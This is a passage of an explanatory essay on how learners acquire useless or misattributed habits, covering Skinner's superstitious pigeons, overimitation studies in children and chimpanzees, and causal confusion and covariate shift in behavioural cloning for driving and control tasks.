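Even if food-seeking routines supply the movements, chance pairings with food might still maintain an existing habit. Several researchers tested this by training pigeons to peck a key for food, then delivering food at similar intervals whether or not the birds pecked. Ingvarsson and Fernandez report that in many of these experiments the birds pecked less and less, often almost stopping, even when the intervals before and after the change matched, at lengths from 5 to 240 seconds. In several of the experiments where pecking continued, coloured lights had come on before the food. Pigeons will peck at a light that regularly precedes food even when pecking prevents the food delivery, so the lights could have kept the birds pecking without chance pairings.

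While the birds had to earn their food, it came immediately after a peck. Once food came on a timer, a second or two could pass between the last peck and the food. A defender of Skinner could point to this looser pairing, but Skinner's own birds never had a tighter one, and he claimed it was enough to form a habit.

To reduce problem behaviour such as self-injury, therapists give people attention, treats or breaks at set times, whatever the person is doing. If chance pairings had a strong effect, this should often make the problem worse. According to Ingvarsson and Fernandez, a meta-analysis found that the treatment lowered problem behaviour by about 1.6 standard deviations, and researchers have rarely reported accidental strengthening. The therapists recorded only a few kinds of behaviour, though, so they could have missed a harmless new habit. Ingvarsson and Fernandez judge that the laboratory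 evidence as a whole does not support adventitious reinforcement.

In an extract from *Upon Further Reflection* on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's website, Skinner is still "quite sure" of the original observation and describes repeating it many times in lectures. Skinner wrote that a hungry pigeon fed every 20 seconds soon shows "a food-getting ritual of unpredictable topography", meaning that nobody can predict its form. Another extract on the site suggests that Staddon and Simmelhag may have challenged the result because it was such good evidence for the power of conditioning, but this remark about their motives does not answer their data.

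A better point about the lectures is that they would have shown pigeons early in training. Ono (1990), in *Superstitious behavior in humans and nonhumans*, doubts that the later experiments replicated Skinner's, because they concentrated on the birds' settled behaviour. The behaviour analyst Andy Lattal, in Aubrey Daniels International's *Are We Superstitious About "Superstitious" Behavior?*, likewise says that results depend partly on how early researchers look and on the details of the chamber. Staddon and Simmelhag did find more variety at the start. In the first three sessions, three of the four birds had no single terminal response. But this variety supports Skinner less than it seems to, because birds shaped by chance pairings should become more different from one another as training goes on, as the learners in the model do. Timberlake and Lucas had the impression that their birds instead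 became more alike.

The form of a pigeon's habit, then, seems to come mostly from what hungry pigeons already tend to do. Rewards still have some influence, since the birds that Timberlake and Lucas had trained to turn moved about more than the others even after they stopped turning. We can see more easily in people whether chance pairings alone can keep a useless action going.

### Useless buttons and a mechanical clown

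In *Experimental control of superstitious responding in humans*, Catania and Cutts (1963) gave people two buttons. Pressing one earned a reward every 30 seconds on average, and pressing the other never did. Most people pressed both. When they switched from the useless button to the working one, a reward could come soon after the useless press. Catania and Cutts then added a delay between a switch and any reward, and the useless pressing stopped. This is good evidence that the habit depended on chance pairings of useless presses with rewards. Ingvarsson and Fernandez object that the change in procedure might itself have altered what people did. The useless button also closely resembled the working one, so the experiment does not show that chance pairings alone can create a habit.

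When rewards don't depend on what the learner does, people form habits less often than Skinner's pigeons appeared to. In *Superstitious Behavior in Humans*, Ono (1987) seated 20 students in front of three levers while a counter added points at fixed or varying intervals of 30 or 60 seconds, regardless of what the students did. According to Ingvarsson and Fernandez, three of the 20 developed consistent superstitious habits.

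Young children may be more susceptible. In *Acquisition of Superstitious Behavior with Children* (Wagner and Morris, 1980), a conference paper that preceded their 1987 article, 12 preschoolers spent time with a mechanical clown. Every 15 or 30 seconds, it dispensed marbles that the children could trade for toys. Between a third and a half of the children acquired habits such as touching the clown or making faces at it. Four others had favourite behaviours that the researchers hesitated to call superstitious, and three did very little. The length of the interval made no difference. The study was small and didn't test students with the same clown, so the gap between its result and Ono's may have little to do with age.

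Children can also connect their actions with irrelevant signals. In *Measuring preschoolers’ superstitious tendencies* (2012), children aged three to five tapped a computer to make a picture appear. On half the trials, a signal came on at a random moment before the picture, and the children tapped more while the signal was on.

### Feeling in control

Psychologists call it an illusion of causality when someone believes that one event causes another although the two are unrelated (the contingency ΔP is zero). Weisz (1981), in *Illusory Contingency in Children at the State Fair*, questioned children who had just played games of chance. Most of the six- to ten-year-olds thought the results could be controlled.

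Adults form useless habits too, especially when things are going well. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe a study in which some participants tried to keep the word "good" on a screen and others tried to stop the word "bad" from appearing, though nothing they did had any effect. Those who saw "bad" only once every six minutes felt more in control than those who saw it every six seconds. A person who does something every few seconds to prevent a rare event will nearly always seem to succeed.

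Reports like these do not show that rewards strengthened anything, because adults can notice a coincidence, turn it into a rule and follow it. Ingvarsson and Fernandez think this explanation is at least as likely. *Reward-Guided Learning with and without Causal Attribution* (2016) better separates the two possibilities. The experimenters told 30 people that each reward came three seconds after the choice that earned it, and people often made another choice in the meantime. They mostly credited the right choice. But the analysis also found a second kind of learning, in which recent choices get some credit for a reward whether or not they earned it, even when people know the true delay. *Assigning the right credit to the wrong action* (2021) links a similar tendency to compulsive behaviour in the general population, and notes that people with compulsions often know that their rituals do nothing.

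A person's own choices can keep an illusion going. In *The road not taken* (2026), two groups of about 150 people saw balls drawn from two bags. One bag came up more often, and one colour was more common. People tended to associate the more frequent bag with the more common colour, and their average ΔP estimates were 0.13 in one group and 0.10 in the other. When they then chose bags for themselves, they favoured the one they thought better, so they had few chances to find out that the other was just as good. Similarly, the learner that always turns left never sees what happens after a right turn.

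### A by-product of useful learning

Learning from coincidence is usually thought to have survived evolution, despite the useless habits it produces, because missing a real connection often does more harm than acting on a false one. Researchers argue in Live Science's *'It's better to be safe than sorry'* that a bias towards crediting one's own actions helps people avoid overlooking anything that works. A cover story in the Association for Psychological Science's magazine similarly traces superstition to a natural tendency to look for connections that might help people control the world.

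A bird can gain energy by trying many movements even if most of them are useless. Suppose a movement uses one unit of energy and an extra meal provides 50. Trying the movement gains energy on average if the chance that it will bring a meal is better than one in 50. A bird that tried 25 different movements, each with a 4 per cent chance of working, would use 25 units and gain 50 on average, although 24 of the 25 would typically be useless.

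That is a reason to try a movement, but hardly a reason to hop more than 10,000 times without food. It also doesn't explain why a bird fed every 15 seconds should keep hopping, when it could learn by standing still for one interval that the food comes anyway. A drawback of fixed habits is that they prevent this discovery, as they do for people who keep choosing the same bag.

Timberlake and Lucas also explain useless habits as by-products, but of an inherited way of finding food. Circling away from a patch of seed helps a pigeon in a field but wastes its time in a cage with one hopper. If useless habits come from inherited routines, animals of the same species should share them, and different species should have different ones. If they come from a general readiness to learn from coincidences, each individual should have its own. The pigeons, doves and chickens fit the first prediction better.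 Human superstitions vary far more, but that is weak evidence that people learn them from coincidences in their own lives, because people also get superstitions from each other.

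## Do people copy useless actions from one another?

In 1989 psychologists at the University of Kansas tested whether a useless habit can pass from one child to another. They told three preschoolers that a certain response earned rewards. Periods with rewards actually alternated with periods without them, and during the reward periods a reward came every 15 seconds on average whatever the children did. Two of the three kept responding for more than 20 sessions, though only in the periods with rewards. The psychologists then showed a video of one of the three to five other children. Two of the five kept responding for more than 15 sessions, again only in the periods with rewards. Ten children who had neither heard the instructions nor seen the video generally did not respond.

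The video seems to have started the habit, and the free rewards seem to have kept it going. But with only 15 children, the result could be due to chance. If two of them would have responded with or without a video, the chance that both would be among the five who saw it is 10 in 105, or about 10 per cent. Later researchers have mostly studied the copying on its own, with larger groups and no free rewards.

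### The hole that led nowhere

Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, used a plastic box with a reward inside. A human demonstrator removed a bolt from the top of the box and pushed a rod into the hole beneath it, where it hit a barrier and did nothing. The demonstrator then opened a door at the front and used the rod to pull out the reward. The box came in an opaque version and a transparent one, which let observers see that the rod in the top hole never reached the tube holding the reward.

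Twelve young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 Scottish nursery children, aged three and four, each tried both boxes. The table gives the median share of rod insertions that went into the useless top hole.

| Group | Opaque box | Transparent box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, transparent box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
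| Children, transparent box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees copied the useless step of using the top hole when they could not see inside the box, and nearly stopped when they could. Those that began with the transparent box also mostly ignored the top hole of the opaque one. The children used the top hole with either box. In a pilot study, children told the experimenter they thought the game was about copying her. In the main experiment, she therefore told the children to do whatever they thought necessary and left the room, but they still copied her.

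The chimpanzees could imitate, as they tended to open the door by lifting or sliding it, whichever they had seen. In a separate test they usually chose a rake that could reach food over one that could not, so they probably understood why the top hole was useless. The comparison between species is less secure than the one between boxes, because the chimpanzees were watching a member of another species. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* (Subiaul, 2016) concludes that even apes raised or trained by people copy unfamiliar actions poorly compared with children.

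Psychologists use the word overimitation for what the children did, which was to copy a demonstrator's unnecessary actions along with the useful ones. *‘Over-imitation’*, a review of 54 studies by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, limits the word to cases in which the imitator could have perceived that the action was unnecessary. The chimpanzees with the opaque box were not overimitating by that definition, because they had no way of telling which steps mattered.

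### Copying in spite of a warning

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, introduced the term "overimitation" and tried to stop children from doing it. Sixty-three children aged three to five watched an adult take toy dinosaurs out of familiar containers, adding pointless steps such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid. The adult praised the children for picking out the "silly" steps. Immediately afterwards, the adult opened some unfamiliar, largely transparent puzzle objects, again with pointless steps, and left the room. The children performed those steps far more often than other children who worked out how to open the objects for themselves. The children who had been best at spotting silly steps copied as much as the rest.

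The experimenter then told each child that the study was over, handed out a prize and, pretending to be in a hurry, asked the child to quickly check that the toys were back inside the puzzle objects. On two of the three objects, the children copied the useless step about as often as before. On the third they copied it less often, but still four times as often as children who had seen no demonstration. In a further experiment, the adult warned 29 children to watch for anything "silly and extra" and to leave it out. Copying did not fall significantly, but with so few children divided between two objects, a moderate fall could have gone unnoticed.

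An experimenter performed a useless step on one half of an object and took a toy out of the other half. Children copied the useless step much more often when a connector joined the halves than when there was empty space between them. Lyons and colleagues argue that the children must have been thinking about causes, because even infants expect objects to affect each other only by touching. A child who copied just for fun would have had no reason to care about the gap.

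The children also did not always copy the adult's exact movements. One useless step was to turn a metal basket, which some children saw the adult do using an awkwardly placed handle. Of those who copied the turn, 78 per cent used an easier grip. A policy trained by behavioural cloning to match the adult's hand movements would reproduce the awkward grip as well as the turn.

Adults also overimitate, even when they don't know anyone is studying them. For *Social Learning in the Real-World* (2016), Whiten, Allan and colleagues placed a transparent box like Horner and Whiten's among the games at Edinburgh Zoo. When a visitor came near, an experimenter posing as another visitor opened the box, using the useless steps too, laughed at the note inside, put it back and walked away. Of 100 people who saw this and then got the note out themselves, 84 performed some or all of the useless steps, compared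 with 18 of 121 people who had seen no demonstration. Of the 84 copiers, 78 also removed the bolt the way they had seen, by pushing or dragging it.

Assignment to the groups was not fully random, because some visitors reached the box before the experimenter could begin and joined the comparison group. This is unlikely to explain a difference between 84 and 15 per cent. Adults copied about as much as children in this study. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* cites earlier experiments in which adults copied useless tool actions more faithfully than preschoolers, so people do not simply grow out of overimitation.

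### Do copiers think the action works?

Lyons and colleagues propose that when children watch an adult deliberately handle a new object, they automatically assume every step is causally necessary. Whiten and colleagues favour a looser account, "copy-all, refine later", in which people copy everything because other people's actions are usually a good guide, then drop the unnecessary parts as they gain experience. They point out that 16 of the 100 visitors copied none of the useless steps, which should not happen if the process were automatic.

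Other psychologists think that copiers often know the step is useless but have social reasons to perform it. They may want to be like the demonstrator, or they may think the whole sequence is the proper way to do things. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) observe that someone who sees a sequence as a rule will think everybody should follow it. In experiments that Whiten and colleagues describe, preschoolers sometimes protested when a puppet left out the useless steps, even if the puppet got the reward.

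Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, gave 94 children aged five to eight tasks they could hardly misunderstand, and asked them directly what they thought of the demonstrated actions. In one task, a demonstrator unclipped a box, tapped the lid twice, took off the lid and removed a toy duck. The experimenter then asked the child to get the duck out as quickly as possible. Across the five tasks, 62 per cent of the children copied a useless action at least once. Children who had watched a person in the room copied an average of 2.9 useless actions, compared with 1.2 for those who had watched a video.

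Afterwards the children rated each action on a scale from sensible, shown as a smartly dressed man, to silly, shown as a clown. Children who had copied a useless action rated it as sillier, relative to the useful actions, than children who had not copied it. If mistaken beliefs about causes drove the copying, the copiers should have rated it as more sensible. But the difference was only just statistically significant, and the children gave their ratings after trying the task. Some may have copied the tap because they thought it was needed, and realised only when they tried it that it did nothing. The effect of a live demonstrator is clearer evidence of a social motive, though eye contact, another social cue, made the older children copy less.

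A purely social explanation has trouble with the kind of action that children copy. Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, showed 61 five-year-olds a box with four useless steps. Forty-five of the children pressed a dummy button on the box, but only ten clapped their hands before starting, although both were part of the demonstration. Of 28 children who had seen no demonstration, three pressed the button and none clapped. Somebody who wants to please or resemble the demonstrator could do so just as well by clapping. (Half of the children without a demonstration also pushed a dummy lever on the box, so pushing the lever says little about copying.)

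The same experiment tested whether children copy people they have reason to dislike. Before the demonstration, one experimenter tore up a colleague's drawing and another comforted the victim. Schleihauf and Hoehl expected children to copy whichever experimenter they watched first, without much thought. Once the other experimenter had shown them a shorter way to open the box, they would have to choose whom to copy, and would stay more loyal to the kind one. At first the children copied an average of 2.1 useless steps from the kind experimenter and 1.6 from the unkind one, a difference that chance could explain. After seeing the short way they performed 1.2 and 1.0, so the gap narrowed slightly instead of widening as predicted. Schleihauf and Hoehl stress that only the children who had first watched the kind experimenter still performed more useless steps than children who saw no demonstration.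 This is weak support for their theory, because the children who first watched the kind experimenter did not differ reliably from those who first watched the unkind one.

Uncertainty about how a task works also seems to increase copying. In *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* (Frick, Schleihauf and colleagues, 2021), 131 nine- and ten-year-olds were asked to get a small bucket out of a bottle, which they could do by bending a pipe-cleaner into a hook. Those who had failed on their own were more likely to copy a useless step from a later demonstration. Children also copied more when the demonstrator used the pipe-cleaner for both the useful and the useless step than when the useless step involved a piece of string. But the useless step also differed between the two cases (a loop in the pipe-cleaner or a circle of string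 around the bottle), so the number of tools may not be the reason. Whether the demonstrator smiled made no difference.

Probably no single explanation covers every case. Marsh and colleagues suggest that mistaken ideas about causes matter more before age five and social motives more afterwards. Recent research fits this only loosely. *I wanna be like you* (2025) tested 73 toddlers of about 18 months and did not find the expected link between overimitation and social affiliation, so that motive may develop later. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation* found that children copied useless actions about as much after watching one person as after watching two people act together. According to *Overimitation and faithful nonsense imitation of 4- to 7-year-old children* (2025), how copying changes with age depends on the task and the type of useless action.

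It is also uncertain how often people overimitate in daily life. Hoehl and colleagues warn that a playful experiment with a strange new object may encourage children to show that they were paying attention. The zoo experiment avoided much of this problem, but it too used a strange new object, and opening it the long way took visitors only a few extra seconds.

### Infants and the lamp

Even very young children seem to be selective about what they copy. In 2002 Gergely, Bekkering and Király showed 14-month-old infants an adult who switched on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free on the table, and others saw her do it while holding a blanket around herself. A week later, 69 per cent of the first group used their own foreheads, but only 21 per cent of the second did. The researchers called this rational imitation, because the infants could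 ignore the odd method and press the lamp by hand if the adult's hands had been occupied, but if her hands had been free, she must have had some reason to use her head.

A later German experiment suggested a simpler explanation, that the blanket distracted the infants. The experimenters gave them five minutes to get used to it before the demonstration. About 70 per cent then copied the forehead press whether or not the adult's hands were free. Moritz Daum, who led the research group, concluded in a Max-Planck-Gesellschaft press release that rational thinking could be ruled out at this age. That goes too far, because other researchers have since replicated the original difference, including in an experiment where the same infants watched both kinds of demonstration. Another proposal is that infants copy movements they can match with their own bodies, and they need their hands on the table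 to bend down to the lamp.

Older children respond to clearer signs that an action was unintended. Horner and Whiten contrast their result with an experiment by Want and Harris, in which the demonstrator made a mistake and said "Oops". Three-year-olds who saw this left out the mistake and learned from the rest.

### Working out which steps matter

Learners can also find out which steps are unnecessary by watching several different demonstrations. Buchsbaum, Gopnik, Griffiths and Shafto proposed in 2011 that children weigh such evidence roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. They showed preschoolers an adult trying out sequences of three actions on a toy that sometimes played music. Some children heard music only after one fixed sequence. Others heard it whenever the sequence ended with a certain pair of actions. Children in the second group were more likely to perform just the pair.

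A smaller example shows how the inference works. Suppose a toy plays a tune, and a child thinks it equally likely that the toy needs only a shake or that it needs a tap and then a shake. The toy plays nine times in ten if it gets what it needs, and one time in ten if it doesn't. An adult taps it, shakes it and the tune plays. Both possibilities make this outcome equally likely, so the child learns nothing about the tap, and would learn nothing from a hundred repetitions. Then the adult rolls the toy instead of tapping it, shakes it, and the tune plays again. The probability that the tap is necessary falls to

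(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.1.

A second success without the tap reduces it to about 0.01.

A child can sensibly copy a step that is probably useless, as long as the step takes little effort. If the tap is necessary, leaving it out lowers the chance of a tune from 0.9 to 0.1, so the expected loss is 0.8 times the probability that the tap is necessary. This is 40 per cent of a tune after the first demonstration, 8 per cent after one success without the tap, and 1 per cent after two. If avoiding the effort of a tap is worth 2 per cent of a tune, the child should keep tapping after the first success without it and stop after the second, which amounts to copying everything and refining later.

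The demonstrator's knowledge also matters. Suppose an adult who knows how the toy works always taps it if tapping is necessary, and taps only one time in five if it isn't. A child starting from even odds who sees one demonstration with a tap should then put the probability that tapping is necessary at 83 per cent. A tap from an adult who is experimenting at random provides no such evidence. In a second experiment, Buchsbaum and colleagues showed children the same pattern of successes, demonstrated either by an adult who claimed to know how the toy worked or by one who did not. The children copied the full sequence more often from the adult who claimed to know.

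Similar reasoning would explain how the infants responded to the lamp, if infants do reason about it. An adult with her hands full would use her head whether or not the lamp required it. The same reasoning may also explain why children still copy useless steps when the box is transparent. They can see that a step looks useless, but they have also seen an adult do it on purpose. It explains the results with the puzzle objects less well, because those children had just watched the same adult perform one silly step after another and had good reason to doubt that every step was necessary.

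### When it pays to copy everything

Faithful copying is most valuable when nobody can easily see what a step does. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate, wash and boil it, and leave parts of it to stand for days. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but enough poison can remain to damage a person's health over years. A cook who dropped the steps that seemed pointless would save a lot of work and notice nothing wrong for a long time.

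People can even improve a technique without understanding it. In a 2019 experiment by Derex, Bonnefon, Boyd and Mesoudi, volunteers adjusted four weights on the spokes of a wheel to make it roll faster down a track. They worked in chains of five. Each person had five attempts and could see the previous person's last two wheels and their speeds. The wheels got faster along the chains, but the volunteers at the end understood the physics no better than those at the beginning. In other chains, people could also pass on a written theory, but this did not improve understanding either, and an incomplete theory tended to narrow what the next person tried.

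However, the volunteers changed the wheel, measured its speed and could keep whatever worked, so they were not copying blindly. Behavioural cloning copies actions without measuring their results.

People often don't test whether a step is necessary, even when they could. The children in Horner and Whiten's experiment had six turns at getting the reward, three with each box, and most kept using the top hole. They saw a fresh demonstration before most of the turns, which may have encouraged them to keep using it. A child who uses the hole every time, like the bowler who twists on every throw, never sees what happens without it.

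## How does a cloned policy mistake a correlate for a cause?

The children who put the rod in the top hole copied a step that did nothing. A cloned policy can copy only useful actions and still perform them at the wrong moments, like the network that braked only when the brake light was on. De Haan and colleagues described this fault in 2019 and called it causal misidentification, but researchers now usually call it causal confusion, after the paper's title.

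### How the past links cues to actions

De Haan and colleagues explain the fault with a causal diagram in which the previous observation and action influence every feature the learner now sees, including those the expert ignores. Any ignored feature can therefore become a nuisance correlate, as the brake light did.

Testing a policy on held-out recordings does not show whether it relies on a correlate instead of a cause, because the same expert's actions shaped those recordings. In a rollout, the policy's own actions shape what it observes.

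The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, a learner can predict the expert's response to every possible intervention on the features only if it has identified exactly which features the expert uses. A policy that relies partly on the wrong features can still do well if its rollouts never reach situations where those features lead to the wrong action.

### Better predictions, worse performance

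To test whether extra information could cause the fault, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the learner's inputs in five standard tasks. Two were MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In these, the previous action was an extra input alongside measurements such as position and speed. The other three were the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, where it appeared as a small digit in the corner of the picture. They did not tell the learner which input was the previous action.

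Networks of the same design also learned from the same demonstrations without this information. In MountainCar and Hopper, random noise replaced it so that both networks had the same number of inputs. The experts were programs that had learned the tasks by trial and error.

All the networks had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grew, the networks that didn't receive the previous action approached the expert's score, while the others needed many more demonstrations to do as well or never did. In Pong, the network that received the previous action predicted the expert's held-out moves better but scored worse when it played, so held-out error was a misleading way to choose between the two.

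De Haan and colleagues also point to a more natural cue than a digit in the corner of the screen. In *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, using 2.5 million frames of driving by the game's navigation system. At each step, a network chose one of nine actions, which combined left, straight or right with fast, slow or stop. Each network then drove ten times at each of eight new places. If the car got stuck for 30 seconds, the game's driver took over, which counted as an intervention.

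De Haan and colleagues compared two of these networks. Both received a view from above, and one also received its car's past positions.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out perplexity (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance between interventions | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Perplexity here is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the expert's action. A value of 0.834 corresponds to a typical probability of 43 per cent, and 0.989 to 37 per cent. The network with the history predicted the expert's actions better, but it drove only about half as far between interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions. Wang and colleagues warn that lower perplexity does not always mean better driving.

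De Haan and colleagues call these results strong evidence that causal confusion is common in realistic settings. The table is good evidence that held-out error can rank two drivers in the wrong order, although the results varied a lot. It is weaker evidence about why the network with the history drove badly, because nobody altered the history during a drive to see how the network responded.

### Searching for the right features

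Before turning to experiments, de Haan and colleagues checked whether recordings alone could reveal the causes of the expert's actions. Standard methods test whether a feature still helps predict the action once the past is known. In MountainCar, the two features that the expert used shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with its action, and the previous action, which it did not use, shared 0.65 bits. Given the past, these figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, so the previous action scored slightly higher than both true causes. The method fails because the car's previous position, speed and action exactly determine its current position and speed, so even a true cause adds no information once the past is known.

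They therefore try out different sets of features. First, they train a single network to imitate the expert from every possible set. For each training example, they randomly choose which features to hide. The network receives the remaining features and a mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which features it can use. It learns to predict the expert's action as well as those features allow. With n features there are 2ⁿ masks, so the trained network contains 2ⁿ policies, and choosing a mask selects one of them.

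The second stage searches for the best mask. If the task provides a score, the program picks a mask at random, runs the policy with that mask for a whole episode and records the total reward (the return). After each episode, it uses linear regression to estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the return, then favours masks that include the helpful features. At the end, it keeps those features and hides the rest.

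In the example of the car with the brake light, suppose a drive scores 1 if the car stops for the pedestrian and 0 otherwise. Of the policies given by the four masks, only the one that uses the pedestrian and not the light scores 1. Including the pedestrian raises the average score from 0 to 0.5, and including the light lowers it from 0.5 to 0. The search therefore keeps the pedestrian and hides the light.

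When there is no score, the program can ask the expert. It collects situations by running policies with random masks, and selects the ones where the policies disagree most. The expert says what to do in each, and the program looks for the mask whose policy best predicts the answers. A frame with a pedestrian in the road and the brake light off would be a good question, because policies that use the light would disagree with those that use the pedestrian.

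Hopper has 14 features and therefore 16,384 masks, and a picture that another program has summarised in 30 numbers has over a billion. The regression assumes that the features' effects add up, so it needs to estimate only one weight per feature.

In MountainCar and Hopper, the search by returns found the correct features and closed most of the performance gap within tens of episodes. De Haan and colleagues compared it with GAIL, which trains a policy by comparing its rollouts with the demonstrations. GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well in Hopper, but having the previous action as an input did not noticeably harm it. This makes sense because relying on the wrong feature changes the rollouts that GAIL trains on.

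Asking the expert closed part of the gap in MountainCar and Hopper, but did not work in the Atari games. It took far fewer questions than DAgger, an earlier method in which the expert says what to do in situations the learner has reached. DAgger needed hundreds of answers in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to get similar rewards.

Both versions of the search need more than recordings. The version that uses returns also has to run bad policies, because it identifies harmful features from their failures. This is harmless in a video game but would be dangerous on a public road.

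### Why the features must be separate

The search works only if each feature is either a cause or a nuisance. A single pixel in a video game can show the ball at one moment and background at the next, so hiding individual pixels would not work. For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues trained another network to summarise each picture in 30 or 50 numbers, using a method designed to make each number represent a separate aspect of the picture. The summaries lost some useful detail, which lowered scores even without the added digit. With the digit present, the search restored scores in Pong and UpNDown to the level of networks trained on summaries of pictures without it. Scores in Enduro also improved.

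To check what the search had found in Pong, the researchers replaced the numbers it had rejected with random values and redrew the pictures. The ball and paddles stayed where they were, but the digit changed or became unreadable. When they instead randomised an equally large set of numbers picked at random, the ball and paddles changed too.

De Haan and colleagues also tested what happens when each input mixes several features. They replaced MountainCar's three inputs with three mixtures that together held the same information. Hiding one mixture removes part of the previous action along with part of the car's position and speed. The reward is minus the number of steps the car takes, so values closer to zero are better. After 30 episodes, the search scored −137 with separate inputs and −145 with mixed ones. After 20 questions to the expert, the scores were −140 and −165. The loss is moderate,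 but this task has only three features. A camera image of a street contains far more, and nobody can list them all in advance. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that they had tested their remedy only in fairly simple, artificial settings.

### Three regimes of covariate shift

Spencer and colleagues object that nothing is confounded when the learner observes everything relevant. Their objection applies directly to these experiments, because the recordings contain the supposed confounder, the previous state and action. They blame covariate shift instead, because the network's few errors occur where feedback makes them grow.

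They sort imitation problems into three regimes.

| Regime | Can the policy represent the expert's rule? | Did the expert visit every state the learner will reach? | Worst-case extra cost of cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required by the definition | Goes to zero with enough data |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, at least occasionally | The smaller of TCuε and T²ε |
| Hard | No | No | T²ε |

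T is the number of steps and ε is the policy's error rate on the expert's data. C is the largest ratio, across all states, of how often the learner visits a state to how often the expert does. In the hard regime C is infinite, because the learner reaches states that the expert never visited. The quantity u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

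For a drone learning to fly through a forest, the easy regime would require a policy that can fly exactly as the pilot does. In the other two regimes, the policy is too simple for that, so it sometimes strays from the pilot's usual path. It can learn to recover if the pilot occasionally strayed to the same places; otherwise, the recordings don't show how to get back.

The invented minute of driving has 600 decisions, so T is 600. The policy that reads the brake light gets two of them wrong on the recordings, so ε is 2/600. The pedestrian is in the road for 30 frames. The driver encounters a pedestrian with the brake light unlit in one frame, and the policy, which never brakes, encounters this in all 30, so C is 30. If the cost is the number of wrong decisions, u is 1. The bound TCuε is then 60, much tighter than the T²ε bound of 1,200. The policy actually makes 30 wrong decisions. If the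 cost counted injuries instead, u would be far larger, because a driver who takes over after a collision cannot undo it.

Training on the states that the learner itself reaches can lower the bound to uTε, which is 2 in this example. DAgger does this by asking the expert what to do in those states. Here ε is the error rate on the learner's own states, so the figure of 2 does not apply to the existing policy, which is wrong in 30 of the 600 frames it meets. The policy would first have to learn to watch for the pedestrian.

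Spencer and colleagues propose a way to approach uTε in the Goldilocks regime without further queries to the expert. They run the policy in a simulator to measure how often it reaches each state, then give a recorded frame more weight in training if the policy reaches that state more often than the expert did. In the example, the one recorded frame with a pedestrian and an unlit light would count 30 times. The policy's weighted error would rise from a third of one per cent to 5 per cent, so using the pedestrian would reduce the error by much more than before. The method can't help if the recordings contain no frame with a pedestrian and an unlit light.

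Their experiments left this method little room to improve on plain cloning, which already did well. With 25 demonstrations, cloning scored 3,258 in Hopper against the expert's 3,554, and −107.8 in MountainCar against −99.6. These are the standard versions of the tasks, without the previous action among the inputs, and de Haan and colleagues also found that cloning worked well on them. Spencer and colleagues repeated earlier experiments in which cloning had done badly, including those of de Haan and colleagues, and report reasonable results with stronger optimisation and different kinds of network.

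That supports their diagnosis, because better training would not help if the cause of the expert's action were missing from the data. It is less reassuring to someone deciding whether a policy is safe to use, because the networks that failed in the original experiments also had almost no held-out error. The usual check therefore did not reveal that their training had been too weak.

### When the expert sees more than the learner

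The expert sometimes uses information that the learner never receives. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of drones that film motorway traffic from above. The footage shows where the cars are and how fast they move, but not the tail lights of the car in front, which drivers also use.

The paper reduces this to an artificial example. The traffic ahead and the tail light are each either 0 or 1, with equal probability and independently of each other. A driver earns a reward of 1 by accelerating when the two numbers match or by holding back when they differ. The expert sees both numbers and always earns 1, but the learner sees only the traffic. For either value of the traffic, the expert accelerates in half of the recordings, so a perfect clone accelerates at random half the time and earns 0.5 on average. More recordings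 would not help, because no rule based on the traffic alone would earn more. The clone fails because it cannot see the tail light, not because it has mistaken one feature for another.

Zhang and colleagues also establish when a learner can match the expert's results. Cloning is valid if the learner has all the expert's inputs and no hidden factor influences both the expert's action and something else in the system, a result Spencer and colleagues cite in support of their objection. If the inputs differ, the learner needs a set of visible features that accounts for every connection between the expert's action and the reward, apart from the effect of the action itself, and should clone the expert using only those features. Without such a set, no method can guarantee success from the causal diagram alone, although the probabilities in the recordings sometimes make a guarantee possible.

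Using more features can make a learner worse at imitating, even with unlimited data. In an experiment based on motorway recordings, the expert's speed depended on the car in front and its tail light, which the learners could not see. The braking of a car to the left depended on the same tail light and on the weather, which also affected the reward. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between each learner's distribution of rewards and the expert's, where 0 means identical. The distance was 0.0018 for a learner that used only the speed of the car in front, and 0.2937 for one that also used the left-hand car's braking.

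The left-hand car helps predict what the expert will do, because both drivers respond to the same tail light. But a policy that copies this correlation makes its own speed depend partly on the weather, although the expert's speed did not. This is the symptom de Haan and colleagues described, in which more information gives worse results, and the argument that enough data would fix it does not apply here.

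*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the analysis to tasks with several actions in a row. In one example, the learner has only video of drivers who also respond to car horns. Applying either analysis requires a correct causal diagram. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, point out that such causal assumptions are often impossible to test with the data at hand.

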